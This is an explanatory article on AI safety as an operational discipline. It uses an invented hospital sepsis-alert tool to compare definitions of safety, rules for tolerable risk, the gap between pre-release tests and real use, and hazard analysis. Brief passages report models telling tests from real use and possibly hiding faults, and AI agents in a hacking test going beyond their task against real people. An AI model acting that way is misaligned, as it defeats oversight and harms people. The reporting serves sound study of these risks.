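# AI safety as a practical discipline: safety culture, processes and assurance for systems in use

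## What does it mean for an AI system in use to be safe?

AI safety as a practical discipline is the work of keeping AI systems acceptably safe while people use them. Hospitals, carmakers, transport operators and sellers of consumer products all do some of this work. They look for ways a system could hurt someone, decide how much risk to accept, monitor the system after its release, and change it or switch it off if problems appear. Engineers developed most of the methods before modern AI, for aircraft, nuclear power stations and chemical plants. "AI safety" is also the name of a research field that studies the behaviour of AI models, including future ones. The two overlap, but a ward manager and a researcher may mean quite different things when they call a system safe.

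Engineers in the older tradition do not use "safe" to mean "free of danger". *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, is advice from two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, to people who write safety standards. It calls this popular reading a misunderstanding, since every product carries some risk, and recommends the term "protective helmet" over "safety helmet". There is less agreement on what "safe" does mean, and the choice of definition determines what a hospital or a carmaker has to measure.

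### A tool that warns of sepsis

Sepsis is a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It can kill quickly, and its early signs look like those of many milder illnesses. Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to detect it (the tool and its numbers are invented). The hospital treats 40,000 adults a year on its general wards, and 2,000 of them develop sepsis. Every fifteen minutes, a model uses each patient's record, including pulse, temperature, blood tests and nurses' notes, to produce a score from 0 to 100. If the score reaches 60, the software sends a warning to the phone of the patient's nurse, who has thirty minutes to go to the bedside and, if the warning looks right, call a doctor. Over a year, the tool flags 8,000 patients, of whom 1,600 have sepsis and 6,400 do not. It misses the other 400 patients with sepsis.

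Harm is injury or damage to people, property, the environment or other protected interests. A death after late treatment is a harm, and so is kidney damage from an antibiotic that the patient never needed. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. For example, a patient has sepsis, no warning has gone out, and no nurse is due to check on the patient before morning. This usage follows Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT whose work has influenced much of the field. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) explains that the definition is useful because it limits attention to states that the system should never be in, which designers can do something about. A hospital can decide who checks on which patients at night, for instance, even though it cannot control who catches an infection. ISO/IEC use "hazard" more loosely, for any potential source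 of harm.

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. ISO/IEC break the likelihood into parts, which for the sepsis tool are how many patients develop sepsis, how often the tool misses them, and how often somebody notices in time anyway.

A control is anything that prevents a hazard or limits the harm that follows. Dobbe counts physical design, operators, organisational rules, regulation and workplace culture as controls. According to ISO/IEC, designers should first try to remove the hazard by design, then add guards, and only then rely on information for users, because guards can fail and people do not always follow instructions. The makers of the sepsis tool could keep the words "low risk" off the screen so that nobody relaxes after reading them. As a guard, the hospital could require a bedside check every four hours whatever the score, with a training leaflet as the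 last resort.

The deployed system is the model together with the software, people, procedures and setting in which it is used. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws the boundary wider, to include procurement, staff incentives and economic pressure. (Some researchers describe a model as safe or unsafe on its own. The comparison with research covers that disagreement.) The operating context is the users, inputs, places and conditions for which somebody has approved the system. The sepsis tool is approved for adults on general wards, with nurses trained to use it and blood results that come back within two hours, but not for the maternity ward.

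### Four definitions

ISO/IEC define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". A hospital that adopts this definition needs a list of hazards, an estimate of the risk from each, and a threshold for tolerable risk set in advance. For a sepsis tool, it would count the patients with sepsis who got treatment late, find out how many of them died or suffered lasting damage, and compare those figures with the threshold. The list of hazards must also cover what ISO/IEC call "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that could be predicted from how people behave. For example, a nurse might take the absence of alerts on their phone as proof that all is well.

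The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines safety differently in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary framework on AI risk: AI systems should "not under defined conditions" lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. Because the definition concerns states, the hospital would count dangerous situations whether or not anyone came to harm. It would also have to log whether the defined conditions held. The definition doesn't set an acceptable level of danger. The tool misses 400 patients with sepsis a year, each of whom is in danger, so on a literal reading the tool is unsafe, as is any ward without a tool where nurses sometimes miss sepsis. NIST makes up for this elsewhere in the chapter by telling organisations to weigh risks, costs and benefits before they deploy. The framework is under revision, but the changes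 now listed in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which come from a White House plan of July 2025, concern misinformation, diversity and climate change, not safety.

Leveson gives the shortest definition, that safety is the absence of losses. The slides for her lecture *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems* count not only death and injury as losses but also pollution, damage to reputation, late product launches and legal trouble. *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) narrows the definition to freedom from unacceptable losses and lets stakeholders decide which losses are unacceptable. The hospital would therefore begin by asking its stakeholders. Patients might name death from late treatment, nurses might add exhaustion from false alarms, and the finance department might mention lawsuits. The hospital would then trace each loss to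 the hazards that can cause it and measure whether the controls work, including whether warnings reach a phone that somebody is carrying and whether that person can leave what they are doing.

*From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) calls the usual view of safety, in which as few things as possible go wrong, Safety-I, and proposes Safety-II, in which as many things as possible go right. A procedure that fails once in 10,000 times works the other 9,999, and almost nobody studies why. The paper also argues that Safety-I makes success hard to measure, because a perfectly safe ward would have no adverse events to count. Its managers could not show that their efforts had worked or argue for money to continue them. In a 2017 lecture, Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, said that hospitals know the numerator, the number of harms, but usually not the denominator,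 the number of cases that went well. Under Safety-II, the hospital would send observers to ordinary shifts to learn how nurses spot sepsis when their phone gives no alert, and what they drop when three warnings arrive at once.

Leveson objects that "things going right" is too vague to guide anyone. The phrase could cover patients enjoying their meals, or a chemical plant meeting its daily quota in the same week that it poisons the neighbourhood. She also denies that Safety-I describes real practice, since hospitals had infection control long before any particular outbreak. The charge of vagueness seems fair, but it does not refute the other half of Hollnagel's case, that a safety manager who looks only at failures learns little about the improvisations that keep a ward running.

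Safety researchers disagree about how far to rely on those improvisations. According to Surfing Complexity's *Safe by design* (2020), Leveson holds that engineers who depend on human adaptation have not done their job, while Hollnagel's side (the "resilience engineering" community) holds that design is always incomplete and people will always have to fill the gaps. Both can be right about the sepsis tool. Night nurses do catch patients it misses, but a hospital that counts on those catches in its plans will be in trouble when it is short of nurses. Hollnagel and his co-authors themselves recommend combining the old view with the new one.

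The definitions differ most clearly after a good month. Suppose nobody died of late treatment in June. By the ISO/IEC definition, the tool stayed within its tolerable level, at least for that month. By NIST's, the question is still open until someone has counted the near misses. Leveson would warn against taking comfort from June, because in her account a run without losses leaves the risk unchanged and makes people overconfident. Hollnagel would want to know what the nurses did. The ISO/IEC definition is practical for an organisation deciding whether to keep a tool running because it contains a threshold, but somebody has to set that threshold.

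### How much risk is tolerable?

ISO/IEC describe tolerable risk as a level that society accepts in a given context. This gives a hospital little guidance, so someone there, perhaps the medical director, has to set the level by a rule that others can inspect. Three such rules are common.

British law requires employers to reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under the test a court set in 1949, in a case against the National Coal Board, a mine owner weighs a risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it, and may leave out a precaution only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), stresses that this differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. An employer must take a precaution even when its costs exceed its benefits, unless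 the employer can show that the costs are grossly disproportionate. An employer would not have to spend £1 million to save five people from bruised knees, but would have to spend it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150. Inspectors usually compare a firm's precautions with recognised good practice instead of calculating costs and benefits. A new technology may have no recognised good practice, in which case HSE tells people to work from first principles.

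Suppose the hospital considers lowering the warning threshold from 60 to 50. The tool would catch 100 more patients with sepsis a year and flag 6,000 more patients without it. At ten minutes a visit, that is 1,000 extra hours of nursing, or perhaps £30,000. On money alone, ALARP seems to require the change, because the sum is trivial for 100 earlier treatments. But the change also creates risk. The share of warnings that are correct would fall from one in five to about one in eight, and nurses who find nothing at seven bedsides out of eight will respond more slowly to the next warning. Unless the hospital hires more nurses, they will also have 1,000 fewer hours for other patients. ISO/IEC caution against measures that reduce one risk but create another intolerable one. The 1949 judgment also left the owner to weigh risk against expense, and the patients who bear the risk take no part in that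 decision.

"No worse than present practice" sounds like a more modest standard, but a system can meet it on average while shifting risk from one group to another. ISO/IEC come close to this standard when they allow comparison with similar products or systems as a way to evaluate risk. In the year before the tool arrived, staff began treatment in time for 1,400 of the 2,000 patients with sepsis. With the tool they manage 1,500, so it meets the standard. But among 300 very old patients, who often develop sepsis without a fever, the number treated in time fell from 240 to 180, because the model relies heavily on temperature and the nurses have come to rely on the model. The other 1,700 patients gained 160 timely treatments, while the oldest lost 60 and were never asked whether they accepted the added risk.

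The comparison can also mislead. Kroll and colleagues recount how Boeing, under business pressure, argued to regulators that a new subsystem on its 737 MAX had already been proven on a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in ways that Boeing did not tell pilots about, and fatal crashes followed. The public may also not accept a system that is only as safe as present practice. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports a judgement that death by autonomous vehicle is a hundred times less tolerable than death in an accident caused by a human driver. In hospitals, by contrast, present practice is a low standard. Hollnagel and colleagues put the failure rate for hospital patients at a few per cent, and up to ten per cent depending on who does the counting.

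A fixed numerical target removes some of this slack. The best-known figures are in HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. As a guideline, HSE treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for almost any group of workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose the risk. Below one in a million, it usually asks for no further reduction. Suppose the hospital adopts the 1 in 10,000 figure and allows one death from the tool's failures per 10,000 admissions, or four a year. Patients with sepsis are already in mortal danger, so doctors will often disagree about whether a missed alert or the disease caused a death. To be 95 per cent confident of meeting the target, the hospital would also need about 30,000 admissions in a row without such a death, which would take nine months. The target also averages the risk over 40,000 people, while all four deaths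 would fall among the 2,000 with sepsis, a rate of 1 in 500. If they all fell among the 300 oldest, the rate would be 1 in 75.

HSE faced the same problem with domestic gas. In the late 1990s, the yearly risk of death from gas, averaged over the population of Great Britain, was about 1 in 1.5 million, low enough that it would usually need no action. But the risk was higher for tenants, often young, whose landlords had skipped a cheap safety check, so HSE stepped up enforcement despite the low average.

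HSE combines the two rules. It sets a fixed upper limit on risk, whatever the benefits, and applies ALARP across a broad middle region below it. The combination makes sense because weighing costs against benefits sets no upper limit on risk, and a limit alone gives nobody a reason to do better than just meet it. For the sepsis tool, it would be wise to apply both rules to each group separately, starting with the very old, and to add a condition that no group ends up worse off than before without a stated reason. This recommendation is still a value judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby call setting such levels a social and political matter that depends on who bears the risk and who gets the benefit.

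### Accurate, reliable, secure and still unsafe

Developers of AI systems tend to report accuracy, which buyers tend to take to mean safety. NIST distinguishes the two. It defines accuracy as closeness to the true values, and reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Safety also differs from security. For Bloomfield and Rushby, safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns the harm its surroundings may do to the system. A security breach can still affect safety. For example, patients may suffer if an intruder raises the sepsis tool's threshold to 95.

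An AI system can work as specified and still be unsafe. Suppose the tool's specification rules out a second warning about the same patient within twelve hours, to spare the nurses. At six in the evening, an 82-year-old woman recovering from a hip operation has a fast pulse and scores 63. The tool sends a warning, and a nurse comes, finds only pain, and treats it. At eleven the woman develops an infection and her score rises to 78, but the tool sends nothing because the twelve hours are not over. The night nurse, who has received no warning, lets her sleep. The second warning arrives at six in the morning, seven hours late, when her kidneys are already failing. The hazard was in the twelve-hour requirement, since the score was accurate, the software never went down, and no intruder tampered with it.

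Experience in aviation supports this. Bloomfield and Rushby state that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from software that failed to meet its safety requirements. They trace the failures to requirements that had omitted a hazard. On the 737 MAX, the engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Kroll and colleagues describe a similar case in health care. American providers used a model to pick out high-risk patients for extra care, and it predicted each patient's future costs as a proxy for illness. Black patients spend far less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. It worked as its developers had specified, and they had been watching for bias.

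Leveson illustrates the difference between reliability and safety with a gun, which is equally reliable in an empty desert and in a crowded shopping mall, but less safe in the mall. Dobbe quotes her stronger claim, that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". For example, a sepsis tool that breaks down every week is unreliable, but its breakdowns may harm nobody if a loud alarm sends the nurses back to their paper checklists. NIST, by contrast, treats validity and reliability as a necessary base for trustworthiness. The two positions are compatible, since a system can fail harmlessly and still be untrustworthy.

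### Models with no single use

All four definitions assume that somebody can say what the system is for. The ISO/IEC definition depends on an intended use, NIST's on defined conditions, Leveson's on stakeholders to consult, and Hollnagel's on an idea of what "right" would be. A general-purpose model, such as the large language models behind chat assistants, comes with none of these by itself. Where a supplier gives no instructions, ISO/IEC fall back on generally understood patterns of use, which for a chat assistant means asking it anything.

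Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the difficulty to the order of the engineering work. Before anyone builds a critical system, engineers describe its environment, state what it must do, analyse the hazards, write safety requirements and check that these cover the hazards. All five steps depend on the application, which the developer of a general-purpose model does not know, so they fall to whoever builds a product on top of the model. American regulators have long worked this way with aircraft. They certify airplanes, engines and propellers, and they look at software only as part of a particular function in a particular airplane.

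Suppose the hospital swaps its scoring model for a language model that summarises each patient's notes and answers nurses' questions. It can approve the summaries for adults on general wards, much as before. But within a week somebody will ask about a drug dose, a hazard the hospital has never analysed. The hospital can block such questions and lose much of what made the model attractive, or allow them and accept an operating context it cannot fully describe. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that developers work through a set of representative applications in detail, not only worst cases, since a minor risk can become intolerable when millions of people are exposed to it. NIST has partly done this by writing "profiles" of its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) for particular technologies and settings. It published one for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for another on critical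 infrastructure in April 2026.

### Where the discipline comes from, and what it adds to a test

"System safety" took shape in American defence and aerospace in the 1960s. According to *System safety* (2018), a commentary on a book by Leveson, engineers there had used standard methods to examine complex new systems and missed problems in how components interacted, until losses and near misses exposed them. The nuclear industry contributed explicit thinking about tolerable risk. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards, traces the regulator's three regions of risk to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. The phrase "safety culture" also came from the nuclear industry, after Chernobyl. The process industries contributed experience with risks to whole neighbourhoods. HSE based its limit for accidents with many deaths on the risk from the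 installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers judged just tolerable after improvements. These traditions never fully merged. Leveson's *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003) still treated system safety, industrial safety and reliability engineering as separate approaches, and matched each to different kinds of industry.

The traditions share the habit of checking again after release. Before the sepsis tool went live, its makers tested it on the stored records of past patients and found that it caught 80 per cent of sepsis cases. That test was useful, but the records could not show how busy staff would use the tool, and they did not cover anything that happened after they were copied. Operational assurance is the continuing work of producing and checking evidence that a system in use remains acceptably safe. It covers the people as well as the model, and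 continues until the system is retired. It also includes reconsidering what level of risk is tolerable, since ISO/IEC expect that level to change as technology and knowledge improve.

In October the hospital opens a cancer ward, where many patients take drugs that suppress fever. The 80 per cent figure is still correct for last year's records, but nobody knows whether it holds on the new ward. Until somebody checks, the ward is outside the tool's operating context, even if the software would run there without difficulty.

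## How does safety in operation differ from safety in research?

Before the hospital extends its sepsis tool to the new cancer ward, someone has to check whether the tool works there. Suppose a university researcher is studying the same model to learn why sepsis models rely so heavily on temperature. She uses old records from five hospitals to train a second version without the temperature readings, compares the two, and publishes her results a year later. Her findings may improve later sepsis models. The hospital's medical director has less time and a narrower question, which is whether the ward's nurses will reach patients with sepsis soon enough if they start using the tool in November.

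Both would say that they work on AI safety. Their work differs on six points:

| | Safety in research | Safety in operation |
|---|---|---|
| Object studied | A model or a class of models, including future ones | One deployed system, with its staff, procedures and setting |
| Question asked | What can such models do, and why? | Is this system still acceptably safe here? |
| Evidence that counts | Experiments, standard tests, deliberate attacks, proofs | Records of use, near misses, incidents and observation, as well as tests |
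| Time span | The length of a project, though the risk may lie decades ahead | From purchase to retirement |
| Who is exposed to harm | Usually few people during the study, perhaps very many later | Today's patients, passengers and customers |
| Who decides | Researchers, funders and heads of laboratories | A manager with authority over the system, within limits set by regulators |

The usual terms do not separate safety in operation from safety in research. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) uses "AI safety" for the whole effort to prevent harm from AI, including organisational procedures and standards, and "alignment" for the technical problem of keeping the aims and behaviour of very capable systems compatible with human values.

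A researcher with unclear results can say so and leave the question open while she collects more data. A medical director deciding whether to switch off an AI tool can't wait in the same way, because leaving it on and switching it off both affect the patients on the ward that night. Operators therefore often have to act on evidence too weak to publish, such as three similar complaints from one ward in a week.

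### Is safety a property of the model?

Much AI safety research tests or modifies a model in isolation. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that such work has limits. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email might tell its reader to click on a link before a deadline. The text is ordinary, and the malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email is to make it refuse to write emails at all.

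Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons and disinformation. Most of what a terrorist would ask concerns biology in general, and a propagandist can ask for an accurate news summary and add the misleading context afterwards. In each case, the conversation doesn't contain the fact that would reveal the harm. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of blocked websites.

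Their claim is narrower than their title suggests. They make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They also say that the argument is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to accidents and bias. The argument does not apply to overreliance on faulty medical advice, where they think studying models makes sense.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replies that developers should sometimes intervene in the model and sometimes in the surrounding system or setting. He argues that choosing between them takes skill and that blanket statements excluding either one are unhelpful.

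The two sides largely answer different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether anyone can judge a model safe without knowing its setting, and O'Keefe asks where to make repairs. Someone could answer "no" to the first question and still conclude that the model is often the best place to make them.

The sepsis tool shows how both views can be right. The same model is acceptable on the general wards, unproven on the cancer ward, and dangerous in combination with a rule that blocks second warnings for twelve hours. No test of the model alone could distinguish these cases, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor. But the tool also misses some very old patients because they have no fever. The hospital could order extra bedside checks for them, or the supplier could retrain the model to rely less on temperature. Retraining would help every hospital that bought the tool and would not depend on a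 tired nurse remembering the extra check, so O'Keefe's point holds here. Retraining would not fix the problem caused by the twelve-hour rule.

Safety is harder to ensure for a general chatbot. Suppose someone asks it how many paracetamol tablets are dangerous. A nurse, a parent whose child has opened the packet, and a person considering suicide might all use the same words, so the model cannot tell them apart, and a refusal could harm the child. The argument up to this point is Narayanan and Kapoor's. But a chatbot user at home, unlike a patient on a ward, has no nurse who will come by in four hours. The company can train the model to include an emergency number in every such answer, which does not inconvenience the nurse or require the model to guess who is asking.

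Another reason to work on the model itself is that other companies build products on it. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, point out that developers build many protections into their own chat apps, and these may be absent from another company's product that uses the same model. Whatever the developer has trained into the model carries over to that product unless someone trains it out.

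### What researchers publish

If safety depends so much on the setting, researchers need to study systems in use. Strauss and colleagues tried to measure how often they do. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "risk", which roughly halved the set, then used an OpenAI model to filter out about two-thirds of the rest. That left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. They used a model to assign each paper to one of eight categories.

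The companies' work focused mainly on two of the eight areas, alignment and testing, and most of it concerned models before release. Strauss and colleagues asked two AI models to estimate what share of the testing papers dealt substantively with live use. The estimates ranged from 15 to 35 per cent, but both models left many papers unclassified. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering, although companies use both widely.

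A separate keyword search covered high-stakes subjects, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and invented facts. For this count, Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. They found 67 papers on these subjects among the companies' 1,527 (4 per cent) and 217 among the universities' 3,578 (6 per cent). The companies had nine on medicine. These are shares of all generative AI papers, whether or not they concern safety. The share devoted to safety in high-stakes uses is therefore smaller, since a paper on drafting hospital letters faster would count towards the 4 per cent, and only about a quarter of the medical papers qualified as safety research.

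The method could also miss relevant work. The medical search terms included "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so the search might have missed a paper about nurses and their patients. The collection ends in March 2025 and leaves out the safety documents that companies publish alongside new models. Above all, published papers are a poor measure of operational work. A company may monitor its chatbot constantly and publish nothing. A hospital's review of its own sepsis tool would appear only if someone at one of the eleven institutions had co-written it. The study is good evidence that outsiders have little material to learn from, but weak evidence about how carefully companies monitor their products.

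Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' priorities to commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. That cannot be the whole explanation, because universities have no commercial chatbot to protect and still reach only 6 per cent. The paper also describes universities' lack of access to data on real use, which probably explains much of their low figure.

### The evaluation gap

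The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that research before release does not reliably predict what happens afterwards, which means that such research is not enough on its own. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisers. It uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between a system's performance in tests before release and its usefulness or risk in the real world. It gives three reasons for the gap: many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) do not measure the ability they are meant to measure, good scores do not guarantee good behaviour with real users, and no set of tests can cover every way in which a system might fail.

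As evidence, Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study in which models that did well on benchmarks still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. The study, *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (2025), by Bhimani, Miller and colleagues, is less direct evidence than this suggests. It tested an AI agent that telephones patients to explain their care, follow up and handle administration, but does not diagnose. More than 6,000 American clinicians, nearly all nurses, evaluated 307,000 calls with four successive versions. The share of correct advice rose from about 80 per cent in the first version to 99.38 per cent in the last, and errors that might have caused minor harm fell from 1.32 per cent to 0.07. Potentially severe errors rose from 0.06 per cent to 0.10 before falling to 0.00, so a new version can be better on average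 even though its worst errors are more common.

The study mainly compares versions of one product, and its abstract does not identify the callers as patients. Hippocratic AI, which makes the agent, also ran the study. In a company announcement, *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, its chief medical officer, Bhimani (2025), uses the results to support letting over 95 per cent of patient calls run on "auto-pilot". The study shows that reviewing a very large number of conversations can find errors and help to remove them, but it provides much less evidence about how well benchmarks predict safety in use.

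The randomised trial in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. Researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what they would do about it. Some used a language model, and others used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases when given the full descriptions directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, and the group without them had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition.

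The transcripts suggest that information was lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out part of the story. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but users often failed to include it in their answers. Two people described the same kind of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

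Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have revealed the problem. Scores on medical exam questions about the same topics were largely unrelated to the results with people. Simulated patients, played by a language model, did better than the real participants and predicted their results only weakly. The participants were acting out scenarios and were not ill, and the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old. Newer models may ask better follow-up questions, but more medical knowledge alone would not be enough, because the old models already had most of what the task required.

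Professional users do not reliably catch a system's errors either. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a study of a language model that advised clinicians in sixteen Kenyan clinics. The advice matched local guidelines in 99 per cent of cases, yet 7.8 per cent of consultations included a harmful recommendation, most often an unsuitable drug. Clinicians followed the harmful advice, at least in part, in 59 per cent of those consultations, or about one in 22 of all consultations. Follow-up found that no patient came to harm as a result, so a clinic that recorded only injuries would have missed these errors.

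Better exams may not help, because many of the failures concern context. In a test on British patient records, *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) counted 178 failures across 148 patients. Failures to reason about the patient's circumstances outnumbered factual errors six to one. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) traces the gap to unstated assumptions, for instance that users will describe their problem clearly. An operator can write such assumptions down and check them. The sepsis tool's 80 per cent detection rate helps patients only if blood results arrive on time and the nurse is carrying the phone, and the hospital can measure both. Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Good behaviour before release may therefore not continue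 afterwards.

Data from live use also have weaknesses. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) followed a language model inside a hospital's record system for four and a half months and judged each answer by whether clinicians accepted it. Acceptance is a sensible measure of usefulness, but it would have failed as a measure of safety in Kenya, where clinicians accepted most of the harmful advice.

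### Harms that allow no trial and error

Hospitals and airlines learn much from past failures. Some researchers fear that advanced AI could cause harms too large to learn from afterwards, such as a permanent loss of human control over it. If they are right, methods from older industries may fail against the most serious risks.

Navaie argues that ordinary AI research shows that a system can do something, whereas alignment research has to show that a system will not do something, even under pressure. A success rate of 99.9 per cent is excellent for most purposes, but the remaining 0.1 per cent could include a catastrophe. Engineers can run a pump until it breaks, but nobody can ethically test a system to failure when failure might harm a whole civilisation. A very capable system might also hide its faults during testing.

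Aviation's design target for catastrophic failures is below one in a billion flight hours. Test flights alone could hardly show in advance that an aircraft meets this target. To be 95 per cent confident, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without such a failure, or 34 years with 10,000 aircraft in the air day and night. Engineers therefore rely on analysing the design, using what they know about how parts fail. For large AI models, that knowledge is mostly missing. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output, and that nobody can yet give robust, quantified assurance that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Navaie accordingly treats the aviation figure as an analogy and does not propose an equivalent for AI.

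Kroll and colleagues take the opposite view. Citing a 2023 paper by Raji and Dobbe, they argue that AI safety is as much a social, organisational and operational matter as safety in older complex systems, and they reject the idea that AI is an alien technology for which people must reinvent safety. On their reading of past disasters, the hazards were usually well known beforehand, and organisations failed to act for social, political and economic reasons. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, for example, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that the rubber seals could fail in the cold. If that is the usual pattern, an industry can learn without an accident, provided that it acts on its warnings, which is partly a matter of culture.

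This reply is only partly convincing. Anyone who studies a disaster knows which warnings to look for, and rarely counts the warnings that no disaster followed. Kroll and colleagues also quote the aviation saying that checklists are "written in blood", which implies that at least some lessons did require accidents. They reject the question of whether future AI could itself be a disaster because they think it distracts from risks in real systems. That may be a reasonable priority, but it does not show that such a disaster is impossible.

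For most systems now in hospitals and on roads, though, Kroll and colleagues have the stronger argument. A missed case of sepsis can be a tragedy for one family, but the hospital can still learn from it and from the near misses around it. Navaie's objection applies where a single event would be unacceptable, and even there it is more an objection to waiting for accidents than to borrowing methods from other industries. He borrows from aviation and nuclear power when he asks researchers to present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. (The discussion of release decisions compares the two schools of safety cases.) He also wants independent checks. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, he found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack test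 of its main claim. Ten papers coded by one person are weak evidence, but the field could adopt independent checks without waiting for a catastrophe.

### What each side needs from the other

Operators need researchers to tell them what to look for. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models given extra training to sound warm. The warm versions were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely than the originals to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well on benchmarks. A hospital would struggle to discover this on its own, because it usually sees one version of a model at a time. Once it knows the result, it can treat a friendlier tone in its notes assistant as a change that needs a safety check. Narayanan and Kapoor want more research of this kind, with red teams, the testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses, giving early warning to the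 people who run defences outside the model.

Researchers need data from operators, including how often people use a system, in what circumstances, and with what results. Strauss and colleagues propose access in tiers. Approved academics would receive limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could compel disclosure. Firms would get legal protection for what they shared, as American banks do when they report suspicious transactions. Medical conversations would need careful handling because they may identify a patient even without a name. Without an arrangement of this kind, researchers will keep testing models on questions that real users may never ask.

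Research and operation overlap inside AI laboratories. Leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell, as Bengio and colleagues note. When engineers let an unreleased model write and run code on the company's network, the model, its permissions, the network and the staff already form a deployed system. The people at risk include employees, customers whose data the network holds, and anyone the model can reach over the internet. A safety check just before public release would come too late to protect them. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, states in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks are now emerging earlier, during AI development.

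In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had gone beyond their task during a test of hacking ability and taken sustained action against real people. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute had given the agents internet access so that they would have the tools of a real attacker. This made the test more realistic but also let the agents reach people outside it. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs them. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing. A separate OpenAI incident in July is covered in the discussion of incidents.

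## How do organisations find out what could go wrong?

Hazard analysis means finding dangers, such as the internet access that the AI Security Institute gave its test agents, before they cause harm. The older methods examine each part of a system for ways it could fail. A newer one starts from the harm and works back to the people or things that should have prevented it. A hospital could use both approaches on its sepsis tool and would find different problems with each.

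### Looking for parts that break

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) dates from military engineering in the 1940s, and hospitals have used it since the early 1990s. A team from several professions draws a flowchart of a process, then lists how each step or component could fail, why, and with what effect. The team gives every failure three scores from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect would be, occurrence is how often the failure is likely to happen, and detectability is how hard it would be to notice (10 means that almost nobody would). Multiplying the scores gives a "risk priority number", and the team starts with the failures that have the highest numbers. One line for the sepsis tool might look like this:

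| Component | Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the nurse's phone | Wi-Fi drops out and a warning does not arrive | Nobody visits a patient with sepsis | 9 | 4 | 7 | 252 |

Detectability gets a 7 because a nurse who receives no warning can't tell whether one was lost or none was sent. Suppose the hospital makes each phone confirm that a warning has arrived, and sounds an alarm at the nurses' station if no confirmation comes within two minutes. The detectability score then falls to 2 and the total to 72. FMEA is good at finding problems of this kind.

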